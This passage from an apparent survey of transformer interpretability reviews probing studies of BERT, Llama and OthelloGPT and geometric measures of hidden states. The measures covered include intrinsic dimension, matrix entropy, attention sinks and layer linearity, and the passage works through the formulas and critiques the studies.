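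Three of the eight tasks were grammatical: labelling parts of speech, phrases, and the dependencies between words. The others were to classify names by type, label semantic roles (such as who acts and who is acted on), decide whether two expressions refer to the same thing (coreference), identify finer properties of an event's participants (proto-roles), and classify the relation between two expressions. In this method, called edge probing, the classifier receives only the vectors for one or two spans of text, so anything it needs from the rest of the sentence must already be in those vectors. For example, to label the role of "toronto" in "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", it receives only the vectors for "smoked" and "toronto".

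Tenney and colleagues located each task in two ways. In the first, the probe receives a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers and learns the weights as it trains. If s_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ, with the embeddings as layer 0 and all weights summing to 1, the centre of gravity is

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s_ℓ

In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If Δ_ℓ is the improvement in score from adding layer ℓ, the expected layer is

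expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ

where the sums start at layer 1. It approximates the average layer at which the probe first gets a case right, leaving out the cases that the embeddings alone can settle.

The centre of gravity and the expected layer can differ considerably. Suppose a model has three layers, and a probe that can use all of them gives a weight of 0.1 to the embeddings and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the layers in order. The centre of gravity is 2.0. If the cumulative probes score 80, 90, 93 and 94, the three layers add 10, 3 and 1 points, and the expected layer is 19/14, or about 1.4. The expected layer is lower because most of the improvement comes from the first layer, while the probe that can use every layer gives most of its weight to the later two.

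On the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the same order for five tasks: parts of speech, phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version had the same general order, with each task at roughly the same relative depth.

The layers used for different tasks overlapped, however. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early improvements to the many cases a classifier can guess from shallow statistics. In the data they used to examine individual sentences, the classifier got 89 percent of parts of speech right from the embeddings alone. The order of the tasks therefore partly reflects how many easy cases each one contains.

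The averages also don't show how widely a task is spread across layers. A task that drew equally on the embeddings and all 24 layers would have a centre of gravity of 12, the same as a task that used only layer 12. The weights for relations and proto-roles were close to equal, and probes for these tasks improved gradually through nearly all the layers. Many names could be classified from the first layer, but the weights for that task leaned slightly towards the higher layers. Grammatical information was easier to localize than semantic information, which was spread across most of the network.

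Individual sentences often departed from the average order. In the Toronto example, the name probe on the 12-layer model first classified "toronto" as a place. It switched to "organization" after the semantic-role probe had identified "toronto" as the thing "smoked". "Organization" is correct because the sentence is about a sports team. Tenney and colleagues suggest that the model used the role to revise the type of name. The probes show only that one classification changed before the other, and both changes could depend on a third piece of information, such as the word "playoffs".

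### Objections to the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined this result and a related study from 2019. They concluded that dividing BERT into surface, syntactic and semantic layers "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using their own probe, GridLoc, which also accounts for a token's position in the text, the stage of training, and the random seed, they found stronger regularities than those in layer depth. They accept that BERT's structure reflects linguistic categories, but doubt that layer depth is the best way to explain it.

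A low weight on a layer may indicate long vectors instead of missing information, because the probe multiplies each layer's vector by its weight. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's, half the weight gives a contribution of the same size. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) adds that the weights can order tasks but don't directly measure how similarly two tasks use the layers. Two tasks with different centres of gravity may still draw mostly on the same layers.

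Results from other models only partly support the pipeline. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) trained probes on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one and found a similar order, but the information for a single task was spread over many layers. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) applied edge probing to several 12-layer relatives of BERT and found that the location of linguistic information differs between them. The pipeline is best understood as an average tendency in BERT rather than a sequence of stages that every transformer follows.

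A different objection is that a probe can learn the task itself. A sufficiently flexible classifier could memorize that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and would then score well on any layer from which it could identify the word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned each word a random label, so that "dog" might always belong to class 17 and "eat" to class 4. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as

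selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 97 percent accuracy on parts of speech and 95 percent on random labels has a selectivity of only 2 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about the hidden states.

Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, an earlier language model built from recurrent networks. Probes on its first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but probes on the second were much more selective. Accuracy and selectivity therefore rank the two layers in opposite order. Selectivity can also rise because individual words become harder to identify from the representations. That would be a form of abstraction, but it wouldn't mean that the model represented parts of speech more clearly.

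Researchers can also design controls to test for a particular shortcut. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) studied phrases such as "day to day", where the same noun appears on both sides of "to". Probes distinguished genuine examples of this construction from phrases that only looked similar. The study then scrambled the word order of genuine examples, which keeps the same words but destroys the construction. A probe that relied only on the presence of a repeated noun and "to" would classify the scrambled versions as genuine. The probes were best at rejecting them at layer 9, for every scrambled order tested. This peak in the late-middle layers is consistent with much of the earlier work on syntax in BERT.

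### Places, dates and board games

Researchers have often probed generative models for facts about the world. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models the names of places, people and works, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the hidden states. Accuracy rose through roughly the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

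This curve differs in kind from the BERT curves because the coordinates of Paris aren't in the text. The rise could come from layers that add facts stored in the model's weights. A location isn't more abstract than a name just because it appears in a later layer, and the probe can't distinguish a retrieved fact from a concept the model built up in steps.

Games provide a cleaner test because the moves determine the correct internal state. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learns to predict legal moves in Othello, in which players flip each other's pieces by trapping them. Its only input is the list of moves. Du and colleagues recount that the original work on OthelloGPT used nonlinear probes to recover the board. Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe worked if its labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

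The choice of labels matters because the players alternate. Let m be 1 if a piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when m · t = 1.

| m | t | m · t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | black |

Plotted on a plane, the two black cases lie at opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates them from the white ones. If a hidden state encoded only m and t, a linear probe for "mine" would be perfect, while one for "black" would do no better than chance on a balanced set of cases, even though the state would contain complete information about both. A linear probe can therefore fail because the experimenter chose a different concept from the one the model represents.

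Du and colleagues trained an eight-layer OthelloGPT, with vectors of 512 numbers, on random legal games. For each square, they trained linear probes to detect whether it was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's piece. The probes were more accurate at deeper layers.

They compared the probes with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The training loss is the error in the rewritten vector plus a penalty on how strongly the features are active. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder receives no labels, so the experimenter has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. In layer 1, the features that best tracked the contents of squares were concentrated on the corners and edges. In layers 2 and 4, they shifted towards the centre, where pieces change owner more often, though some still tracked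 edge squares.

With the same method, scores for the contents of squares rose with depth, but scores for stability peaked in the early-middle layers. A piece is stable if it can't be flipped for the rest of the game. Du and colleagues labelled the stable pieces in 104,000 board positions and looked for features that were more active when a piece was stable. They scored each feature on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest score listed was 0.88 in layer 1, 0.95 in layer 2 and 0.90 in layer 4, and it fell to about 0.85 in layers 5 and 7. Most features that scored above 0.8 were in layers 2 to 4.

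The features may represent something simpler than stability. The two best scores in layer 2 were for corners, and a piece in a corner is always stable. A feature meaning "this corner is occupied" would therefore score well even if it did not represent stability. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may combine simpler patterns of corners and edges. The results also varied between random seeds.

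They conclude that sparse autoencoders reveal clearer and more distinct features than linear probes. However, their autoencoder board maps count features by how well they predict a square's contents, while their probe board maps count MLP neurons whose weights point in a direction similar to a probe's. This difference in measurement could explain part of the contrast.

### Rules that carry over to new words

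A stricter test of abstraction is to train a probe on one kind of surface form and test it on another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues did this in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models* (2026), using patterns of repeated words. In the pattern ABBA, the first and last words match, as do the middle two, so "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow it.

They made two vocabularies with no words in common. For each of six patterns (AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB), they generated 20 sequences from each vocabulary. Every sequence contained two complete examples of the pattern and the first three words of a third. The probe had to identify the pattern from the vector at the last word. A probe trained on one vocabulary was tested only on the other, so it could not succeed by memorizing words. The reported accuracy is the average of both directions.

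The probe's input was also unusual. Instead of the whole hidden state, Zhang and colleagues used only the update from a single layer:

Δ_ℓ = h_ℓ₊₁ − h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the state that enters layer ℓ. This shows what each layer adds, and so can distinguish a layer that writes the pattern into the stream from a later one that merely leaves it there.

In Qwen3-8B, the main model Zhang and colleagues studied, updates from the middle layers best predicted the pattern. As a control, they trained a second probe to identify the last visible word from the same updates, and its accuracy did not show the same rise in those layers. The vectors from the two vocabularies were also arranged most similarly in this region, where their intrinsic dimension was lower. They report the same broad result for the 4B and 14B versions of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and an instruction-tuned 12B Gemma 3. The region was wider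 in the larger Qwen model and less sharply defined in Gemma.

This is better evidence of abstraction than an ordinary probe provides, because the same classifier works when every word has changed. But some of its success could come from recognizing only how the pattern begins. The three words of the unfinished example follow AAB, ABA or ABB, each of which fits two of the six patterns. A classifier that recognized only this beginning could score 50 percent by guessing between the two, compared with 16.7 percent by chance. Accuracy has to exceed 50 percent to show that the vector also contains the pattern's fourth step, which the model can learn only from the earlier examples.

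The control is not an exact match either. The word probe was trained and tested within a single vocabulary, using a compressed version of the updates and at most 120 sequences, so it may perform poorly for lack of examples. Its accuracy also measures what a layer adds, and the residual stream can keep a word's identity even when the layer's update doesn't encode it. The result fits a model that adds a description of the pattern without replacing the words.

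### Contexts that carry over to new stimuli

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) applies two measures from neuroscience to a task with a hidden rule. The model sees a made-up word such as "baf" or "teq" and has to answer "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, depending on the word, and a wrong answer earns nothing. After 15 to 32 trials, the rule reverses without warning, which swaps the correct answer for every word. Each of the two rules is a context.

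After the switch, a model that has learned each word separately has to get each word wrong once, but a model that represents the context can reverse all its answers after one mistake. Zeng and Wang tested 11 Llama and Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in 30 sessions each. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy was significantly above chance on the first new word after the one that revealed the switch. Only 16.2 percent of sessions with the unmodified models met this standard.

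Zeng and Wang then asked whether the hidden states represented the context in the same way for different words. Ordinary decoding accuracy, from a probe trained and tested on all conditions, can't show this, because the probe could learn a separate cue for each word. The first of their two measures, cross-condition generalization performance, is a probe's accuracy on conditions left out of its training. They divided the trials into eight conditions by context, answer and reward, four in each context. They trained a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart using three conditions from each, then tested it on the remaining two. The score is the average accuracy over all 16 ways to choose the two test conditions.

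To compute the second measure, the parallelism score, Zeng and Wang paired each of the four conditions in one context with a different condition in the other. For each pair, they subtracted the average hidden state in the first context from the average in the second, which gave four vectors. They averaged the cosines between these vectors, repeated this for all 24 possible pairings, and kept the highest average. A score of 1 means that changing the context moves the hidden state in the same direction in every pair.

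A small example with two words and vectors of three numbers shows how these measures differ from ordinary decoding.

| | Separate codes | Shared code |
|---|---|---|
| "baf", context 1 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| "baf", context 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| "teq", context 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| "teq", context 2 | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Decoding accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Generalization to the other word | 50% | 100% |
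| Parallelism score | 0 | 1 |

With separate codes, a probe trained on both words can add the second and third numbers and identify the context every time. A probe trained only on "baf" learns to use the second number, which is always 0 for "teq", so it always assigns "teq" to context 1. With a shared code, a probe trained only on "baf" also works for "teq".

In the real models, Zeng and Wang used versions of both measures to test whether a reading of the context carried over between words, and whether a reading of the word carried over between contexts. They excluded the embeddings and the last layer, and divided the remaining layers into lower, middle and upper thirds.

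| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Word, all layers: generalization | 0.992 | 0.994 |
| Word, all layers: parallelism | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| Context, all layers: decoding | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Context, all layers: generalization | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Context, all layers: parallelism | 0.407 | 0.495 |
| Context, higher layers: decoding | 0.843 | 0.922 |
| Context, higher layers: generalization | 0.814 | 0.916 |
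| Context, higher layers: parallelism | 0.451 | 0.534 |

The identity of the word was almost perfectly readable in both kinds of session, even in the lower layers. The context became easier to read and more consistent across words as depth increased, and both measures peaked in the higher layers. The models therefore gained a representation of context that applied across words while still keeping each word's identity. But the parallelism score was only about 0.5 even in the higher layers, so the direction for context still differed considerably from word to word.

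The abstract variable appears later in these results than in those of Zhang and colleagues, where it peaked in the middle layers, but the two studies measured different quantities. If a middle layer writes a rule into the residual stream and later layers leave it there, the accuracy of a probe on updates will peak in the middle layers, while that of a probe on hidden states will stay high through the last layer. The tasks also differ, and tracking an unannounced reversal may take more steps than recognizing a repeated pattern.

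Model size is a possible confound. Larger models showed inference more often (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.83), and the context was easier to decode from their hidden states. Zeng and Wang tested significance by shuffling the labels "with inference" and "without inference" across sessions, without keeping each model's sessions together. Some of the difference between the columns may therefore be due to model size.

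Their training experiments avoid this problem because they compare the same models before and after training. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 76.1 percent in an evaluation that used new made-up words. On the eight-condition versions of the measures, generalization for context rose from 0.591 to 0.666 and parallelism from 0.481 to 0.638. The increases were larger in the middle and higher layers than in the lower ones.

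In another experiment, the researchers trained the models only to make the difference vectors parallel, with no reward for predicting the right answer. This raised the share of sessions with inference to 43.2 percent. Applied to the higher layers alone, the training improved accuracy on the first new word after a switch by 20.6 percentage points. The gain was 16.6 points for the middle layers and a statistically insignificant 4.8 for the lower ones. This suggests that the arrangement of the hidden states affects behaviour. But the training objective grouped the hidden states by their true context, answer and reward, which also gave the models information about the task, so the improvement can't be credited to parallel directions alone.

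### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Zeng and Wang's data also show that a model may not make good use of a property that a probe can read. Just before each new word appeared, a probe could identify the context with about 0.90 accuracy even in sessions without inference, and it generalized across conditions about as well. The models in those sessions still failed to reverse their answers reliably after a switch. A partial explanation is that the probes used correct trials from the whole session, including late ones, when the model had seen many examples of the current rule. The context may have been less clear immediately after a switch. Or the information may have been there, and later layers made little use of it.

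Tenney and colleagues likewise warned that finding a pattern in BERT with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it. A hidden state contains many by-products of earlier computation. For example, if an Othello model tracks which squares hold the current player's pieces, a linear probe can count those pieces by adding up the squares. The model doesn't need this count to find a legal move, and even a perfectly accurate probe for it would not be evidence that any layer had computed it.

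A probe also can't show what a model computed a representation from, as with the two versions of the landform neuron. Even if a probe can read the individual words at layer 5 and the context at layer 20, attention may have assembled the context from earlier answers and rewards along a separate path. To test whether the model uses the context, an experimenter could shift the hidden state along the context direction while the model runs and check whether the answer changes from "left" to "right".

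## Geometry: how the cloud of hidden states changes shape with depth

A probe tests for one property that the experimenter chose in advance. Researchers can also treat the hidden states of many tokens or texts at each layer as a cloud of points and measure its shape: how many directions it fills, which points lie close together, and how both change from layer to layer. This requires no labels, but it doesn't show what the directions represent, so most studies compare the shape with probe results.

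### One word in many contexts

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) made the first such measurements, comparing the vectors of the same word in different sentences to see how much context changes them in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo. Two occurrences of the same word had a higher cosine similarity than two different words, but the similarity between occurrences was much lower in the upper layers. At every layer of all three models, a single fixed vector per word explained on average less than 5 percent of the variance in that word's vectors.

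At every layer, the vectors also pointed in some directions more than others. Two unrelated words can therefore have a fairly high cosine similarity, so the similarity between two occurrences of "bank" means little unless it is compared with the usual value at that layer.

The growing spread of a word's vectors is compatible with abstraction but doesn't require it. In the "river bank" example, attention alone moves the vector for "bank" away from the one in "savings bank".

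Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) examined how the training task affects what information a token's vector keeps in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. They trained three six-layer transformers on the same data from the same initial weights. One predicted the next token, one filled in masked tokens as BERT does, and one encoded sentences for translation. At each layer, they gathered the vectors of 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and sorted them into 10,000 clusters. They then estimated the mutual information between a vector's cluster and the identity of its token.

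In the next-token model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In the masked model, information about the current token fell at first, then recovered in the top two layers. In the translation model, it fell only slightly. Voita and colleagues found similar curves with a second method. For each of 100 words, they mixed 1,000 occurrences with 9,000 occurrences of similar words, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is", and counted how many of a vector's closest neighbours were occurrences of the same word.

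Attention can recover the lost information from neighbouring tokens, and the training task requires this. The masked model must predict the original token, so its top layers rebuild a specific word from what Voita and colleagues call a more generalized representation. Its middle layers are therefore more abstract than its last layer.

Syntax followed a similar course in the next-token model. Voita and colleagues used grammatical tags that describe how a word combines with the words to its left and right. With depth, the left-context part of the tag at first mattered more to which vectors were neighbours, then mattered less as the right-context part became the more important of the two.

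Clustering and nearest-neighbour comparisons detect only large differences between vectors, so they can miss the small traces of a token's identity that Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm used to recover prompts.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a cloud of vectors is how many numbers are needed to locate a point within a small region of the cloud. If each vector has 4,096 coordinates, the intrinsic dimension can be lower than 4,096. For example, points along a curved wire in a room have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is one because the distance along the wire is enough to locate them.

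The simplest estimator, TwoNN, uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second-nearest, r₂. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as the d-th power of its radius. If the points are spread evenly nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. The chance that r₂ is more than x times r₁ is then a ratio of two volumes:

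P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half the time. In 20 dimensions this happens about once in a million cases, because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. It follows from the formula that the logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d, which gives the estimate

d ≈ 1 / mean of ln(r₂/r₁)

A mean log-ratio of 0.05 therefore gives a dimension of 20.

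A related measure, information imbalance, compares the neighbours of the same texts in two spaces, A and B, such as two layers. For each text, the researcher finds its nearest neighbour in A and looks up that neighbour's rank in B, where rank 1 is the closest.

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

With 10,000 texts, an average rank of 500 gives a Δ of 0.1. If A is unrelated to B, the average rank is about 5,000 and Δ is about 1.

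The measure depends on direction. Towns that are close on a map have similar longitudes, so Δ from the map to longitude is small. But towns with similar longitudes may be far apart north to south, so Δ from longitude to the map is large.

### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied both measures to five language models: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and divided them into batches of 10,000. They used the last token's hidden state to represent the whole sequence, because it is the only one that can depend on all 20 tokens. They estimated dimension with a generalization of TwoNN that compares more distant neighbours,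 which let them choose a scale at which the estimate was stable.

The intrinsic dimension was far below 4,096 at every layer, on the order of 10. In four of the models, it had a peak that began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the peak came later, at about layers 17 to 23. All the models had a second peak near the end, but it was as high as the first only in OLMo.

Two controls indicate that the main peak depends on learned processing of language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens of each collection before cutting it into sequences, the dimension stayed low at all layers. Shuffled text is at least as varied as ordinary text, so variety in the input alone can't explain the peak. An untrained Pythia model also had no peak, but one emerged and grew during training.

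To find out what happens at the peak, Cheng and colleagues trained probes at each layer on five tasks. Two tasks involved surface features, with probes predicting a sentence's length in tokens and whether it contained a particular word. In the other three, probes predicted whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it made sense, and whether it described two events in a plausible order. Accuracy on sentence length began to fall steeply at or just before the start of the peak. Accuracy on the grammatical and semantic tasks reached or approached its maximum within the peak and then stayed roughly level, as did accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting toxic comments.

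OPT is the most informative case because its peak comes later than in the other models. Its changes in probe accuracy also came later, so they didn't occur at a fixed depth across models. Probes could easily recover sentence length until OPT's peak began, and accuracy on the other tasks levelled off later too.

Texts also changed neighbours. Those that were close together at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so Δ from the peak to the first layer was high. This shows that the initial arrangement no longer determines which texts are close. Cheng and colleagues go further than the measure allows and infer that the peak layers no longer contain the information in the initial representation, but the tokens may still be recoverable. Some surface information became easier to read again after the peak. Accuracy at detecting particular words rose, probably because the model was preparing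 to choose a specific next token.

Two texts that were neighbours in the peak layers of one model also tended to be neighbours in the peak layers of another. Neighbours in Pythia and OPT, the models with the highest peaks, predicted neighbours in the other models better than neighbours in the other models predicted those in Pythia and OPT.

Cheng and colleagues then compared the peak with each model's surprisal, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Surprisal was lower when the peak started earlier (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01) and when the peak was higher, though the evidence for height was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations rest on 15 points, one for each combination of a model and a text collection. The three points from each model share the same weights, so the p-values overstate the evidence from what are only five models. Three of the points with a late start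 come from OPT.

In their interpretation, a model completes a first full analysis of the text during the peak and uses the remaining layers to refine its prediction. The results support only part of the common account. The probes do show a shift from surface features to grammar and meaning, but it is concentrated in one stretch of layers, and accuracy doesn't keep climbing after it. The tasks are also fairly simple, so they can't rule out further abstraction that they don't test for.

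### The opposite reading: meaning where dimension is low

In an earlier study, *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) linked meaning to low dimension. They mainly studied transformers trained on proteins and on images. In three protein models, the intrinsic dimension rose to between 20 and 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to a long plateau between 5 and 7, and rose again at the end. In the two larger image models, it peaked at 28 and 32, dropped to about 22 at 40% of the way through the layers, and later formed a second, shallower peak.

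To measure meaning, they calculated the share of each item's nearest neighbours that belonged to the same class. For proteins, the classes were groups with a common ancestor but very different sequences, which makes this a demanding test of whether the representations depend on surface form. The share rose during the peak, reached about 0.8 on the plateau, and dropped to 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For photographs in 300 classes, the share was highest where the dimension was low, reaching 0.35 in the largest model.

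Valeriani and colleagues compare these models to autoencoders, which compress their input and then reconstruct it. On this view, the early layers expand the data, the middle ones compress it into abstract features, and the last ones restore the detail needed for the output. They checked language models only briefly. In Llama-2 70B, the dimension had three peaks and two low points, and sentences with the same sentiment were most often neighbours at the first low point.

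The two studies thus associate meaning with opposite extremes of dimension. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens instead of using only the last token's vector, and tested for meaning by comparing nearest neighbours instead of training probes.

An example shows why the second difference matters. Suppose two classes of text lie 2 units apart along one direction, and texts also vary independently along n other directions, with variance 1 in each. The average squared distance between two texts is 2n if they are in the same class and 2n + 4 if they aren't.

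| Other directions | Squared distance, same class | Squared distance, different classes | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20 | 40 | 44 | perfect |
| n = 2 | 4 | 8 | perfect |

A probe can ignore the other directions, so it works equally well whether there are many or few of them, but nearest neighbours reflect the class reliably only when there are few. A property could therefore become readable by a probe while the dimension is high, then come to dominate the distances after the dimension falls. The protein results fit this sequence, since the class share was already rising during the peak in dimension. This remains a conjecture for language models because neither study applied both tests to the same vectors.

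### The compression valley

Other research describes the middle layers of language models as a place of compression, using a measure called matrix-based entropy. To compute it, the researcher puts a set of hidden states into a matrix Z, one per row, and finds the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the amount of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If pᵢ is the share belonging to direction i, the entropy is

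S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and exp(S) can be read as an effective number of directions. Four equal shares give 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2, although the vectors still extend in four directions.

A cloud can therefore have low entropy without having a low intrinsic dimension. If the sample is dense enough for neighbours to differ in all four directions, the intrinsic dimension in the second case is still 4, because the estimator counts the directions in which nearby points vary. Entropy depends on how the total length is distributed across directions, so one very large direction can bring it close to zero.

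*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) computed the entropy of the token representations within a single text at each layer. In Pythia-410M, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, a pattern that later work calls a compression valley. The valley deepened during training and was more pronounced in larger Pythia models. Entropy stayed high throughout BERT and was fairly flat in Mamba, a recurrent model.

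They also used every layer of several models to produce text embeddings (one vector per text, used for search or sorting) and scored these on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task some middle layer did better than the last, and the average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 percent across models. Choosing the best of many layers after seeing their scores favours the middle slightly, but the best layers were consistently near mid-depth, which chance would not produce.

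Skean and colleagues suggest that compression helps by removing noise while keeping what matters. Their own comparison between models weakens this explanation, because middle layers also beat the last one in BERT and Mamba, which have no deep valley. A simpler explanation is that the last layers specialize in the training task, which would apply to all three models.

Cheng and colleagues' peak and Skean and colleagues' valley occur at similar depths, but the peak is measured across thousands of texts, using one vector from each, while the valley is measured across the vectors within one text. If each of 100 texts had all its tokens along a single line, and each line were perpendicular to the others, there would be one effective direction within each text and 100 across the texts. A model in this state would compress each text while keeping different texts well apart.

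### One token with a huge vector

Even that picture may overstate what the valley represents. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) traced the valley mainly to a single token, the special marker that many language models place at the beginning of a text. In the early layers of the models they studied, this token's vector suddenly grew to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its earlier scale. Researchers call such extreme values massive activations.

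The effect on entropy follows from a short calculation. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest eigenvalue is at least as big as the total squared length along any direction one chooses. Along the direction of the first vector, that total is M plus whatever the other vectors contribute, so

largest share ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

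where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of R that lies along the first vector. Take a text with a first vector of length 100 and 100 other tokens with vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to one another and to the first. Then M is 10,000, R is 100 and α is 0, and the largest share is 99 percent. The effective number of directions for the whole text is about 1.1. Without the first token it is 100.

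In Pythia-410M, the entropy bound from this inequality almost exactly matched the measured values in the middle layers. Across six models, changes in the length of the first token's vector had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy. These models included Llama-3-8B and Pythia-6.9B, in which Cheng and colleagues had found their peak, so the same models have both a peak and a valley. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each text, so their cloud didn't include the first token's huge vector.

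Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the cause directly by deleting what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token in Llama-3-8B. That token's vector then stayed within about twice the length of the others, and entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

The deletion also eliminated attention sinks, in which heads direct much of their attention to a token with little meaning. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy still has to attend somewhere. If it attends to a token whose value vector is close to zero, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues counted a head as a sink if it gave the first token at least 0.3 of its attention on average. In the unmodified model, 85 to 100 percent of heads were sinks, and after the deletion none were.

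One proposal is that models work in three phases. The first 20 percent or less of the layers mix information between tokens. The next layers, up to about 85 percent of the depth, compress it, while attention sinks limit further mixing. In the last layers, the other tokens' vectors grow until the first token's vector no longer dominates, and attention becomes more selective. Classifiers trained on hidden states did best at relative depths of 25 to 75 percent, whereas next-token predictions improved up to the last layer.

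The evidence for the first token's role in the valley is strong, but it makes the word "compression" misleading. A low entropy for the whole text doesn't show that the model has summarized the words or dropped their details. In the example above, the other 100 vectors remain perpendicular to one another and have lost nothing. The deletion experiment also doesn't show that the valley makes middle layers good sources of embeddings. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) offers some evidence against that idea. It selected layer 10 of Evo, a genomic model, for its embeddings, just before massive activations and compression appeared at layer 11.

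### How much one layer changes the cloud

The measures so far describe the cloud at each layer. Anton Razzhigaev and colleagues studied the step between layers in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (2024). They took the hidden states X before a layer and Y after it, centred both and scaled them to the same total size of 1, and looked for the single matrix A that best turns one into the other:

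linearity = 1 − minimum over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

A score of 1 means that one matrix reproduces the layer's effect on every token. The scores were close to 1 in all the models tested, which generate text from left to right.

The residual stream raises the linearity score automatically, so a high score doesn't show that each layer is a linear step. If every layer were linear, the whole chain would amount to a single linear step, which would be a problem for layered abstraction. But when a layer's update is perpendicular to the vector it is added to and a tenth as long, a linear map that leaves the vector unchanged already scores about 0.99, even if the update is entirely nonlinear. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) therefore defines a second version of the score that excludes the residual part.

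Averages can also hide rare but important cases. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that these are rare features that strongly influence the model's behaviour. The "riverbank" neuron in the earlier example would produce this pattern because it is inactive on most text.

*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) compared several measures of change on the same 31 models and 30 tasks. Six of the models were base language models. The other 25 had been trained further to produce text embeddings, and 13 of these were built on bidirectional networks like BERT.

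One measure compares the main directions of the cloud at two layers. Jiang and colleagues kept enough directions to account for 95 percent of the variance in the last layer, and used the angles between corresponding directions at the two layers as a distance. Another measure compares each text's nearest neighbours at two layers. If a text has ten nearest neighbours at each layer and five are the same, the layers share 5 of 15 distinct neighbours, a retention of 0.33. The two measures can give different results because rotating the whole cloud changes its main directions but not which texts are neighbours.

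| Models | Relative depth of the sharpest turn in the main directions | Neighbour retention, last third of layers minus first third |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding models that read both ways | 0.56 | +0.015 |
| Embedding models that read left to right | 0.89 | +0.144 |
| Base language models | 0.78 | +0.121 |

In the left-to-right models, texts changed neighbours more in the early layers than in the late ones, which fits Cheng and colleagues' account of early analysis followed by refinement. But the main directions of the cloud turned most sharply in the late layers. In the models that read in both directions, neighbours changed at about the same rate throughout, so we can't assume that results about the middle layers of BERT and its relatives also hold for models that generate text.

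Among the 25 embedding models, those whose main directions moved furthest between input and output tended to score higher on the 30 tasks. The rank correlation averaged 0.64 and was significant for 28 of the tasks. The models also differ in size and training, so the correlation doesn't show that moving these directions further improves a model.

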